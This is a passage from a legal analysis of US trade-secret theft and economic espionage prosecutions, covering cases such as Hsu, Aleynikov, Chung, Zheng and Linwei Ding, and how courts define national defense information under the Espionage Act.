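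Prosecutors charged the defendants with attempt and conspiracy under section 1832. The defendants asked for complete copies of the documents, arguing that they could not have attempted to steal trade secrets if the documents contained none. Lawyers call this defense legal impossibility. The standard example is a man who shoots a corpse, thinking it is a living person. By then, the Third Circuit was the only federal appeals court that still accepted the defense for any attempt crime.

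Judge Rendell, writing for the Third Circuit, refused to allow the defense of legal impossibility under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA). She reasoned that Congress had wanted a comprehensive law against the theft of secrets, and that the defense would force agents to show real secrets to the people they suspected of trying to steal them. Prosecutors can therefore charge attempt or conspiracy even if the secret is fake. For an attempt, they must prove that the defendant meant to steal what he believed was a trade secret and took a substantial step toward doing so. For a conspiracy, they must prove an agreement to steal and at least one act by a member to carry it out.

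The Sixth Circuit found this reasoning persuasive in another sting case, according to *Yang v. United States*, a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court. But in *Lange*, the Seventh Circuit doubted that selling information everybody already knew could be a substantial step toward theft merely because the seller did not understand what a trade secret was. It did not have to decide the question, because Lange had real secrets.

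### Keeping the secret during the trial

*Hsu* was also a dispute about who could see the documents. A prosecution that revealed the secret would defeat its own purpose, and a House report on the Act warned that owners might refuse to cooperate for fear of this. Section 1835 therefore requires judges to issue whatever orders are needed to keep trade secrets confidential, as far as the rules of procedure and evidence allow. The government can immediately appeal an order to disclose a secret.

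In *Hsu*, the government proposed an order under which the judge would check Bristol-Myers's redactions in private and only the redacted documents would be used at trial. The defendants proposed one that would let their lawyers and experts see everything, with the documents kept under seal and returned or destroyed afterwards. The trial judge chose the defendants' version, mistakenly believing that prosecutors had charged a completed theft. The Third Circuit reversed, because the defendants didn't need to know whether the documents contained real secrets to answer a charge of attempt. But Bristol-Myers employees alone had decided what to black out, so the court said that if the defendants raised other defenses, such as entrapment, the trial judge should check whether the redactions covered only confidential information and whether any of it mattered to those defenses.

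The Third Circuit did not decide what a defendant charged with completed theft may see. The trial judge had thought that such a defendant has a constitutional right to examine the alleged secret, because its existence is an element of the crime. Other judges may agree, so prosecutors who charge completed theft should expect to show the secret to the defense's lawyers and experts, and to rely on the judge to keep it from everyone else.

 

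The government's right to an immediate appeal is also limited. In a 2006 case, the trial judge ordered prosecutors to specify which of the materials they had already handed over were the trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors could not use section 1835 to appeal, because the order did not require them to disclose anything new. They could only seek mandamus, an order that appeals courts rarely grant.

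### Code that was never for sale

Until the end of 2012, section 1832 covered only secrets relating to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce, and Aleynikov was released because of that wording.

He earned $400,000 a year writing code for Goldman's high-frequency trading system, which makes large volumes of trades in fractions of a second. In 2009 he accepted a job at more than $1 million a year with Teza, a Chicago startup that wanted to build a similar system. On his last day at Goldman, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its code to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and of transporting stolen property, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

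The Second Circuit reversed both of Aleynikov's convictions. Chief Judge Jacobs read "placed in" commerce to mean already on the market, and "produced for" commerce to mean on its way to market. The trial judge had held that Goldman produced the system for commerce because it used the system to trade. Jacobs objected that this would make "placed in" redundant, since companies produce everything they sell in order to engage in commerce. Goldman never intended to sell or license its system, and its profits depended on nobody else having it, so the code fell outside the statute even though the bank's secrecy helped to show that it was a trade secret. The stolen-property charge failed because that law covers physical goods, and Aleynikov had uploaded intangible code.

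Judge Calabresi agreed with the result but found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt such conduct. He asked Congress to revisit the law, and it did so that year. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2012), Representative Scott of Virginia estimated that the code could have saved Aleynikov's new employer up to $10 million and two years of programming. The *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012* (2012), which became law on December 28, replaced the old phrase with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. According to Orrick's *President Obama Signs into Law the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act* (2013), Senator Leahy, the Act's sponsor, explained that the new words would cover Goldman's code because the trading system operated in interstate commerce every day.

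The old wording would already have covered a drawing of a missile the company sells. The change matters more for a contractor's internal tools, such as a program for pricing its bids.

Even before the amendment, Aleynikov's defense did not protect everyone who stole trading code. Samarth Agrawal, a former trader at the bank Société Générale, had copied and printed thousands of pages of code. In 2013 the Second Circuit upheld his stolen-property conviction unanimously and his trade-secret conviction over a partial dissent by Judge Pooler, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013).

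### Thefts committed abroad

American criminal laws normally apply only inside the United States, but the EEA also covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American organization, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offense in the United States. Courts in civil cases under the same provision have held that this act need not be a complete theft, and one trial court has held that the defendant need not have committed it personally.

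The Act covers an American engineer who hands over a drawing in Singapore, because she is a U.S. citizen. If she copied the drawing in California as part of a scheme with the foreign buyer, prosecutors can charge the buyer too. But the Act may not apply to foreigners who agree abroad to steal an American company's secret if nobody takes any step toward the theft in the United States.

### Peter Williams and the eight exploit components

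Peter Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defense company L3Harris. According to Lawfare, Trenchant finds software vulnerabilities and develops exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break into devices. Their value depends on secrecy, because a software maker that learns of a flaw can fix it.

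Between April 2022 and August 2025, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The company meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, some of it for follow-on support, and received $1.3 million. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts.

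The broker advertised that it resold exploits to customers including the Russian government. Prosecutors called it "Company 3" in court, but details read out at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero, a firm the US Treasury later sanctioned, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. Prosecutors did not accuse L3Harris or Trenchant of wrongdoing.

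On October 29, 2025, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, neither of which required proof that he meant to help Russia. According to the Justice Department, he admitted stealing the eight components, selling them to the broker and costing his employer $35 million.

### Chenguang Gong and the missile sensors

Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, joined a research company in the Los Angeles area in January 2023 to manage the design of circuits for infrared sensors. Between about March 30 and April 26 of that year, he transferred more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices. He moved over 1,800 of them after accepting a job with one of the company's main competitors.

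The files included blueprints for sensors that detect nuclear missile launches from space and for sensors that help military aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology*. Many had markings such as "PROPRIETARY INFORMATION" and "EXPORT CONTROLLED". According to an FBI affidavit cited in the Justice Department's 2024 *Engineer Arrested for Allegedly Stealing Trade Secret Technology*, the company, together with the US government and others, had invested tens of millions of dollars a year in the technology for more than seven years. Prosecutors treated the secrets as the company's even though the government had helped fund the technology.

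Gong pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets. In his plea agreement, he admitted transferring the files and agreed that the intended loss exceeded $3.5 million, though prosecutors valued the technology at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Investigators had also found that from about 2014 to 2022 he repeatedly applied to Chinese government programs that recruit experts based outside China, proposing to develop components with military uses. According to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, prosecutors argued before sentencing that the theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. They did not have to prove this to convict him, and his job with an American competitor already suggested who might profit from the files.

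### What prosecutors gain and give up

Section 1832 suited the evidence in both cases. Williams sold to a private broker, and the $1.3 million he received was enough to show that he intended someone other than his employer to profit. The FBI found some of Gong's files on devices at his temporary home in California, and the Justice Department's announcements do not allege that he sent them abroad. An export charge would have required proof of an actual or attempted export and proof that the data were on the Munitions List. For the trade-secret charge, the "EXPORT CONTROLLED" markings were only further evidence that the company protected its files and that Gong knew they were sensitive. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that anything he or Williams took was classified.

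The main drawback of charging theft of trade secrets is the ten-year maximum sentence for each count, which is half the maximum for an illegal arms export. Multiple counts can partly make up for this. Williams faced up to twenty years on two counts. The fine can also be much higher than the usual $250,000 maximum, because a general federal rule allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. A loss of $35 million would allow a fine of up to $70 million.

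Prosecutors also depend heavily on the victim. Someone from the company has to explain what the secret is, why it is valuable and how the company protected it, and then answer a defense lawyer's questions about lapses in security. A protective order can keep the technical details from the public, but the company still faces cross-examination. A guilty plea avoids that, and both Williams and Gong pleaded guilty.

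The requirement of economic benefit excludes some thieves. Suppose the missile engineer gives her drawing to a foreign navy, expecting no payment and wanting only to strengthen its defenses. Prosecutors would have trouble proving that she intended anyone to gain economically, though they could charge economic espionage, for which a strategic benefit to a foreign government is enough. If she instead posts the drawing online to protest against the missile, intending no benefit to any company or government, neither EEA offense applies, and prosecutors would have to use the export or espionage laws.

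## Proving that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government

To prove economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Thieves rarely leave written evidence of whom they meant to help. Many steal for a business that hopes for state funding or state customers, and judges and juries have disagreed about when that hope amounts to an intent to benefit the state.

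### How section 1831 differs from section 1832

Section 1831 has an element that section 1832 lacks, but it does not require prosecutors to prove three things that section 1832 does: an intended economic benefit, an intended or expected injury to the owner, and a link to interstate or foreign commerce. The missile engineer who gives her drawing to a foreign navy is therefore guilty even if she believes that her employer will lose nothing.

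Judge Nardini (2024) explained for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Zheng* that the benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as economic. Prosecutors do not have to show that a foreign government received the secret or gained anything from it, because the section concerns what the defendant intended or knew. Either intent or knowledge is enough, so an engineer who sells the drawing purely for money is guilty if she knows that the buyer is a foreign navy.

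A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of a foreign government. "Foreign instrumentality" is much broader and covers any institution, company or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state arms factory clearly qualifies, but a startup with a grant from a city government is a harder case. The Act does not define "sponsored", so jurors have to decide how much sponsorship is substantial.

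### When the intent must exist

The defendant must have the required intent or knowledge while committing the charged act. Section 1831 covers the same acts as section 1832, including possession of a secret that the defendant knows is stolen. Possession can continue for years after a file is copied.

Suppose the engineer copies her drawing in March to impress a private employer, then decides in June to offer it to a foreign navy. In March she commits only theft of trade secrets. In June she still has the drawing, knows that she stole it and now means to help a foreign government, so prosecutors can charge her with economic espionage for possessing it. But they have to tell the jury that the charge rests on her possession in June. Prosecutors successfully used a possession theory against Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer. Linwei Ding was acquitted partly because prosecutors did not present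 one clearly.

### Six documents out of 300,000 pages

Chung spent most of his career at Rockwell and Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space division in 1996. He analyzed stresses on the space shuttle's forward fuselage. FBI agents came across him while investigating Chi Mak, the naval engineer who tried to export data on quiet propulsion. In Mak's home they found a 1987 letter to Chung from Gu Weihao, a senior Chinese aviation official, asking for information about airliners and the shuttle. They also found a list of requests for aviation technology, to which Mak had no access.

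In August 2006 agents began finding Boeing documents in Chung's trash, hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. On September 11 they searched his house with his consent and found more than 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents. About 250,000 of those pages were in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house. They concerned the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter, among other things.

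Chung's case was difficult to charge because most of the evidence that he had helped China was about twenty years old. In 1985 he had written to a manager at a Chinese aviation trading company about what information to bring on a visit. An aircraft factory he toured in Nanchang gave him a list of technical questions, and he later sent answers and manuals. Gu's 1987 letter suggested cover stories for a trip to Guangzhou and recommended Mak as a safe channel for information.

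Congress did not pass the EEA until 1996, and prosecutors had only five years after a crime to indict. The grand jury indicted Chung on February 6, 2008, so prosecutors had to prove crimes that took place, or were still going on, after February 6, 2003. They had no direct evidence that he had given anything to anyone in China after that date. He flew there in December 2003, but they could not show what he did on the trip.

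Prosecutors solved the problem of dates by charging Chung with possessing the documents, which he still had on the day of the search. They charged six counts of economic espionage, one for each of six documents. Four of these documents concerned a phased array antenna that NASA had considered for the shuttle, and two concerned the Delta IV rocket.

Every count required proof that the document contained a trade secret, which was not easy to show even for these six. Boeing engineers had presented material similar to two sets of antenna slides at a NASA-sponsored conference, in front of competitors, but the number of elements in the antenna remained secret. A Boeing engineer testified that this number would reveal that the antenna did not need an active cooling system. The other two antenna documents listed tasks and working hours, which could help a rival underbid Boeing on later contracts.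 Chung did not dispute on appeal that the Delta IV documents contained trade secrets.

Prosecutors also charged Chung with conspiracy, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, making a false statement to the FBI and obstructing justice, according to *Memorandum of Decision*, Judge Carney's ruling after a 2009 trial without a jury. Carney acquitted Chung of obstruction and convicted him of the rest.

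Evidence from 2001 onward connected the old letters to the documents under the house. In 2001 Chung gave talks in China on the shuttle. Before another trip in 2002, he downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted database, then used correction fluid to hide user names, dates or other details on more than a third of them. His journal recorded 21 sessions in early 2003 of entering and organizing specifications. He told agents that he had taken the documents home because he planned to write a book.

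Prosecutors did not claim that those specifications were trade secrets, so their best evidence of Chung's intent concerned documents outside the espionage counts. Chung argued on appeal that intending to send China technical papers in general was not the same as intending to send it these trade secrets. Judge Graber, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Chung* (2011), rejected the argument. She held that, given Chung's history, Carney could disbelieve the story about the book and reasonably infer that Chung still intended to benefit China after February 2003 and that this intent extended to the trade secrets.

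The other charges required more than proof of Chung's own intent, which was enough for economic espionage. To convict him as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors had to prove that Chinese officials were still directing or controlling him. For conspiracy, they had to prove an agreement that was still in force. Chung wrote to Gu in February 2003, but nobody knew what the letter said, and Gu had last asked for information in 1988 and had retired by 1992. Graber found the evidence about Gu insufficient, but she upheld the conspiracy conviction because of Chung's dealings with Mak, whose name and telephone numbers appeared on one of the downloaded specifications.

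Viewing the evidence in the prosecution's favor, the Ninth Circuit asked only whether a rational judge could have connected the letters from the 1980s to the antenna slides in 2006, despite the long gap between them. But Chung, unlike most later defendants, had sent material to Chinese officials at their request.

### Employers, investors and customers

In 2007, customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport found Motorola documents in the luggage of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer who was about to fly to China on a one-way ticket. She had been working for a Chinese company that supplied telecommunications technology to China's military. The judge, who tried the case without a jury, convicted her of theft of trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage. The Seventh Circuit upheld the theft convictions in 2013. Prosecutors could not appeal the acquittals, so the appeals court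 did not rule on how much the Chinese company's military business showed about her own intent.

Prosecutors were less successful against Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge, engineers at NetLogic Microsystems, a California chip designer. They alleged that the two men planned to start a company using stolen chip designs and to seek money from the 863 program, a Chinese government fund for high technology. In 2009 a jury acquitted them on some counts and could not agree on the others, and the government later dropped the case. A plan to seek money from a government is weak evidence, on its own, of intent to benefit that government, because it mainly shows that the applicant hopes to gain personally.

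Walter Liew, a California consultant, sold DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to state-owned companies in China's Pangang Group. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit upheld those convictions in 2017. Because the Chinese state owned the buyer and wanted the technology to build a factory, prosecutors did not need to infer a benefit from Liew's opinions or from national policy. The Justice Department dismissed its charges against Pangang itself in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*.

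State ownership alone does not guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, with economic espionage and conspiracy. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted the company after a trial without a jury and gave no written reasons, so it is unclear which element prosecutors failed to prove.

### Xiaoqing Zheng's turbine seals

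Zheng developed turbine seals for General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York. He also helped start two companies in China that planned to make seals for turbines and aircraft engines. When he told GE about one of them, GE warned him not to use its proprietary information. In 2017 and 2018 he encrypted GE files and hid them inside ordinary-looking images. He emailed himself one of these, a picture of a sunrise, with the subject line "nice view". He also emailed GE files to Zhaoxi Zhang, his nephew and business partner in China.

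Zheng argued that prosecutors had to prove that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. He pointed out that the section's title refers to espionage, which usually means spying by a state. He also relied on a 1996 statement by the bill's Senate managers, who did not want prosecutors to use the section against foreign corporations without evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity".

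Nardini disagreed because the section mentions a foreign government only as the intended recipient of a benefit. "A volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited" by a foreign government, he wrote. He thought the senators were concerned about foreign companies with no government ties, and that their statement was in any case advice to prosecutors rather than a limit on the crime.

To show whom Zheng meant to benefit, prosecutors called a political scientist, Cheng Chen, who testified that China's five-year plan at the time gave priority to aircraft engines and industrial gas turbines. An application to a provincial committee, found on Zheng's computer, also described these engines and turbines as a top priority of the plan and promised that his seals would fill a gap in China. In January 2017 he drafted a report asking local leaders to give special attention to his "national key technology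 project". Zhang told him in a message that a provincial committee had approved the 50 million investment they had applied for.

Nardini held that jurors could find that Zheng intended to benefit either China itself, by helping it make its own turbines, or foreign instrumentalities, including two public universities and a state-owned engine institute with which his companies had signed or drafted agreements. Either finding would support a conviction, even though Zheng also wanted to make money.

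Nardini went further and held that jurors could treat Zheng's own companies as foreign instrumentalities. Local officials had helped form one, both had tied their business plans to national policy, and Chen had testified that the line between public and private bodies in China is very blurred. Nardini cited a 2023 Sixth Circuit decision that a defendant's joint venture with a Chinese chemical company was an instrumentality. This reasoning is hard to limit, because many Chinese technology startups apply for local grants and praise the national plan in their applications. If that is enough for state sponsorship, a person who steals secrets for almost any of them risks an espionage charge, and the senators' distinction between commercial theft and economic espionage means little.

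The dates helped prosecutors show that Zheng was interested in state support before the thefts. He and Zhang were already meeting local officials in March 2016, and in June 2017 he sent himself the first hidden files that prosecutors described.

The jury nevertheless convicted Zheng only of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on the remaining seven, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets under section 1832, which people tend to think of as the lesser charge. Jurors do not give reasons, but one possible explanation is that only section 1832 requires an intended or expected injury to the owner.

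As in *Hsu*, the conspiracy charge also meant that prosecutors did not have to prove that the files contained real trade secrets. The trial judge told jurors that it was enough if Zheng "reasonably believed" that they did. Zheng wanted her to say "firmly believed", but Nardini held that the law does not require the belief to be especially firm. He was unsure why the judge had included "reasonably", and suggested that she had borrowed it from cases such as Liew's, in which appeals courts had upheld the convictions.

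### Linwei Ding's uploads and downloads

Ding worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. He copied text from Google's internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he transferred 1,255 documents this way, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

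The first indictment of Ding, in March 2024, charged only theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors added the economic espionage counts in February 2025. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss them, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria refused, agreeing with the Second Circuit that section 1831 does not require such involvement. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that Ding had disclosed the files to anyone, because the section covers copying and possession.

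But Chhabria had doubts from the start. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In his June ruling, he wrote that their claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", Law360 reported.

The Wire China pieced together Ding's dealings from messages and documents shown at the trial. In May 2022, the month of his first uploads, he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing technology startup. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In August, the chairman asked whether Ding could tell colleagues about Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. In April 2023, the two men pitched a supercomputing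 project to three venture capital firms, but none invested.

Ding then joined a startup program run by the investment firm MiraclePlus and formed his own company, Zhisuan. That autumn he approached state bodies.

| Period | Google's files | Ding's business contacts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | He uploads them to his personal cloud account | Rongshu and venture capital firms |
| October and November 2023 | They remain in his account | The state-owned Lingang Group, a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing and a university in Sichuan |
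| December 2023 | He downloads them to his personal laptop | He is seeking investment in China when Google questions him |

In his slides for a November presentation to investors, Ding proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform and then adapt it to domestic conditions. He listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank among his prospective customers.

The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026, and the next month he asked Judge Chhabria to acquit him despite the verdict. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria warned prosecutors that they faced an "uphill battle", according to Courthouse News. In June he told them that it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October.

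On June 29 Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but postponed his decision on the espionage counts. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

On August 20, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts. Nothing at trial had indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria wrote that the evidence from September to December 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He called it "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on an element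 of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, defense lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. This makes some sense, since a man who changes his business plan every few months is unlikely to have been working toward a partnership with the state all along.

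### The government's best answer

At the June hearing, prosecutor Casey Boome answered Chhabria by arguing that jurors could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. The evidence for this was weak, because Ding was dealing with a startup and venture capital firms during the uploads.

Molly Priedeman made a better argument, that downloading the files in December was a different means of committing the same crime, with the same secrets and the same goal. This largely removed the timing problem, because by December Ding had been courting state-owned companies for weeks. The charges allowed this theory, since the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* cited the paragraphs of section 1831 on stealing, copying and possessing secrets. Under *Chung*, simply keeping the stolen files in November 2023 could have been economic espionage if Ding by then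 intended them to benefit the Chinese government.

Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft of trade secrets. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial.

In August, Chhabria was not persuaded by the evidence from the autumn either, so a few sentences might not have been enough. But his reasoning about that evidence is open to attack. A state-owned company that buys a supercomputing platform benefits from having it, and the seller presumably knows that. Section 1831 requires only knowledge, and under *Zheng* a defendant can intend both to enrich himself and to benefit a government.

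The defense can reasonably reply that the offense itself must benefit the foreign government. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding opened the notes after uploading them or forwarded them to anyone, and he could have meant to sell the state his own expertise without using the files. His slides about replicating Google's platform weaken this argument, but they do not mention the files. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, could rule for either side. It is bound by *Chung* but not by *Zheng*.

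The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted that prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict. They can do so because a higher court can restore the verdict without a second trial, as the Ninth Circuit did in the case of Yi-Chi Shih, the engineer who exported microwave chips. The Justice Department did not immediately announce whether it would appeal in Ding's case. In October 2026, while Ding's own appeal was pending, the State Department sanctioned his business network, MLex reported. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*) and did not require the State Department to prove Ding's intent to a jury.

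### Evidence that has been enough and evidence that has not

Courts have upheld convictions for economic espionage, or for conspiracy to commit it, on the following evidence:

- **Past deliveries to officials.** Chung had answered Chinese officials' requests in the 1980s, lectured in China in 2001 and kept similar documents, including trade secrets, until 2006.
- **A sale to a state-owned company.** Liew sold the stolen process itself to Pangang.
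- **Requests for state support made while the thefts were going on.** Zheng sought local government funding, promised to serve the national plan and negotiated with state universities during the same period in which he took GE's files.

The following evidence has failed to produce a lasting conviction:

- **An employer with military customers.** Jin's work for such a company left the trial judge with a reasonable doubt about her intent.
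- **A plan to apply for government money.** The jury did not convict Lee and Ge.
- **Contacts with state bodies that began after the theft.** Ding approached them about six months after his last upload, and prosecutors did not ask the jury to convict him of espionage for what he did with the files later.
- **Correspondence with unknown contents.** Chung's 2003 letter to a retired official did not prove that the two men were still conspiring.

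## Charging espionage when the stolen information is a defense secret

If prosecutors can show that a stolen drawing is national defense information, the Espionage Act does not require them to prove that it was a trade secret, that it was exported or that the thief meant to profit. Its owner and its value to a competitor don't matter either. The drawback is that the trial will be about a defense secret, and the defendant may threaten to reveal others.

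### Keeping a secret, passing it on and delivering it abroad

Section 794 covers what most people would call spying. Under the U.S. Code, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant delivered something to a foreign recipient, or tried to;
2. it was a document, object or piece of information relating to the national defense;
3. the defendant intended it to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that it would be.

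Section 794 covers foreign governments, armed forces and political factions, along with their agents, employees and citizens, so the recipient does not have to be an official. An engineer who emails a Secret drawing of a missile seeker to a private firm abroad may therefore have violated the section, but prosecutors would have to show she had reason to believe the drawing would help the firm's country as well as the firm.

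Section 794 also applies when the foreign nation is friendly to the United States. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, pleaded guilty in 1986 to conspiring to violate it.

Section 793 does not require a foreign recipient. It contains several offenses, and the required state of mind differs among them.

| Subsection of 793 | What the defendant does | State of mind |
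|---|---|---|
| (a) | Enters, flies over or otherwise gets information about a defense site | Aims to obtain defense information, intending or having reason to believe that it is to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| (b) | Copies, takes or obtains a defense document or object | As for (a) |
| (c) | Receives a defense document or object | Aims to obtain defense information, and knows or has reason to believe that someone obtained the item illegally |
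| (d) | Has lawful access, and passes the item to someone not entitled to it or refuses an official demand to return it | Willfulness |
| (e) | Has no authorization, and passes the item on or fails to return it | Willfulness |
| (f) | Is entrusted with the item, and lets it be lost or stolen or fails to report a known loss | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the loss |

Subsections (d) and (e) are the most important for employees. An engineer with a clearance who reads a Secret drawing at her desk has lawful access to it, so she violates (d) if she gives it to a friend without a clearance. If she takes it home without permission, her possession becomes unauthorized, and prosecutors would normally use (e). Under that subsection, willfully keeping the drawing is a crime even if no official has asked for it back.

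Both subsections also require that "information" be something the defendant "has reason to believe could be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judges have generally applied this requirement only to information that is not in a document or object. It would protect an engineer who describes the seeker over dinner with no reason to think the description could be used in either way, but not one who willfully hands over the drawing.

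Willfulness can be hard to prove against people outside the government and its contractors. In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), with conspiring to pass on defense information they had heard from officials. Neither man had a security clearance at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling in AIPAC Case Interprets Espionage Act Narrowly*, Judge Ellis required prosecutors to prove that the two men knew the information was closely held and could harm the United States, and that they knew the recipients were not authorized to have it. An engineer who has a clearance and was trained in the rules will find it harder to deny knowing these things.

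Subsection (f) covers people who did not intend to disclose anything. Sahag Dedeyan, a mathematician at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that worked for the Navy, brought home a classified study that his cousin photographed for the Soviet Union. A jury convicted Dedeyan of failing to report the photographing, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in 1978.

Conspiracy to violate either section carries the same maximum penalty as the offense itself. Section 794 also makes it a crime in wartime to collect or publish information about military forces with the intent that it reach the enemy.

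### What makes information a defense secret

The Espionage Act does not define information "relating to the national defense", so courts have had to define it. The leading case is *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for naval intelligence in California, sold Mikhail Gorin, a Soviet agent, the contents of more than fifty reports, most of them about Japanese activities in the United States. The indictment had three counts, which the U.S. Supreme Court described as obtaining documents connected with the national defense, delivering them to a foreign agent, and conspiracy.

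The two men argued that the Act protected only the kinds of places and things it named, such as forts and ships, and that it would be too vague if it went further. The Court disagreed and read "national defense" broadly, to cover the armed forces and related activities of national preparedness. It held that the Act was not too vague because it punished only people who intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. The Court also held that the jury must decide whether particular information relates to the national defense.

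This definition alone would cover a great deal of ordinary industrial information, since steel and aircraft output both affect a country's readiness for war. The Second Circuit narrowed it in *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine, a former car company manager, had sent Germany reports on the American aviation industry, compiled from newspapers, technical journals, correspondence with manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. Judge Learned Hand reversed his espionage conviction. Hand reasoned that it was plainly lawful to send abroad what the armed forces had published, and he saw no reason to treat information they had never tried to withhold any differently. It did not matter that Heine had combined scattered facts into something useful to Germany.

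Later courts turned this into a requirement that the government hold the information closely. Some judges treat this requirement as part of the definition of national defense information, but the judge in a 2001 Florida trial of Cuban agents listed it as a separate element, according to *Exhibits to Trump response to order requiring proposed jury instructions verdict form* (2024). That filing, from the prosecution of Donald Trump over documents at his Mar-a-Lago estate, also quotes the test in Dedeyan's case, which was whether disclosure could damage the national defense or the information might be useful to an enemy.

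In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), the Fourth Circuit considered how much public information defeats an espionage charge. Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer, gave four classified documents to an FBI agent posing as a South African official. She argued that much of their content was already available in public sources. The court answered that an official document is not public until the official information in it is lawfully available. A foreign government learns more from the Pentagon's own assessment of a weapon's weaknesses than from outsiders' guesses, because it can rely on the assessment.

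*Heine* and *Squillacote* are compatible, but they leave the missile engineer only a narrow defense. She can repeat the seeker's range if the Navy has published it, but she cannot send the official document abroad if the only public figure is an enthusiast's estimate on a website or a leak of the official one.

### Classified, but perhaps not a defense secret

A classification marking makes these elements much easier to prove. It is evidence that the government was guarding the information and that an official expected its disclosure to do damage. It also warns the reader, which helps to prove willfulness. The clearance rules show who was entitled to see the document.

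The Federation of American Scientists noted in *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* that the word "classified" does not appear in section 793. Judge Ellis held in the AIPAC case that classification is not strictly necessary for a conviction and not always sufficient. An official may have classified a document needlessly, or failed to mark one that the government was guarding.

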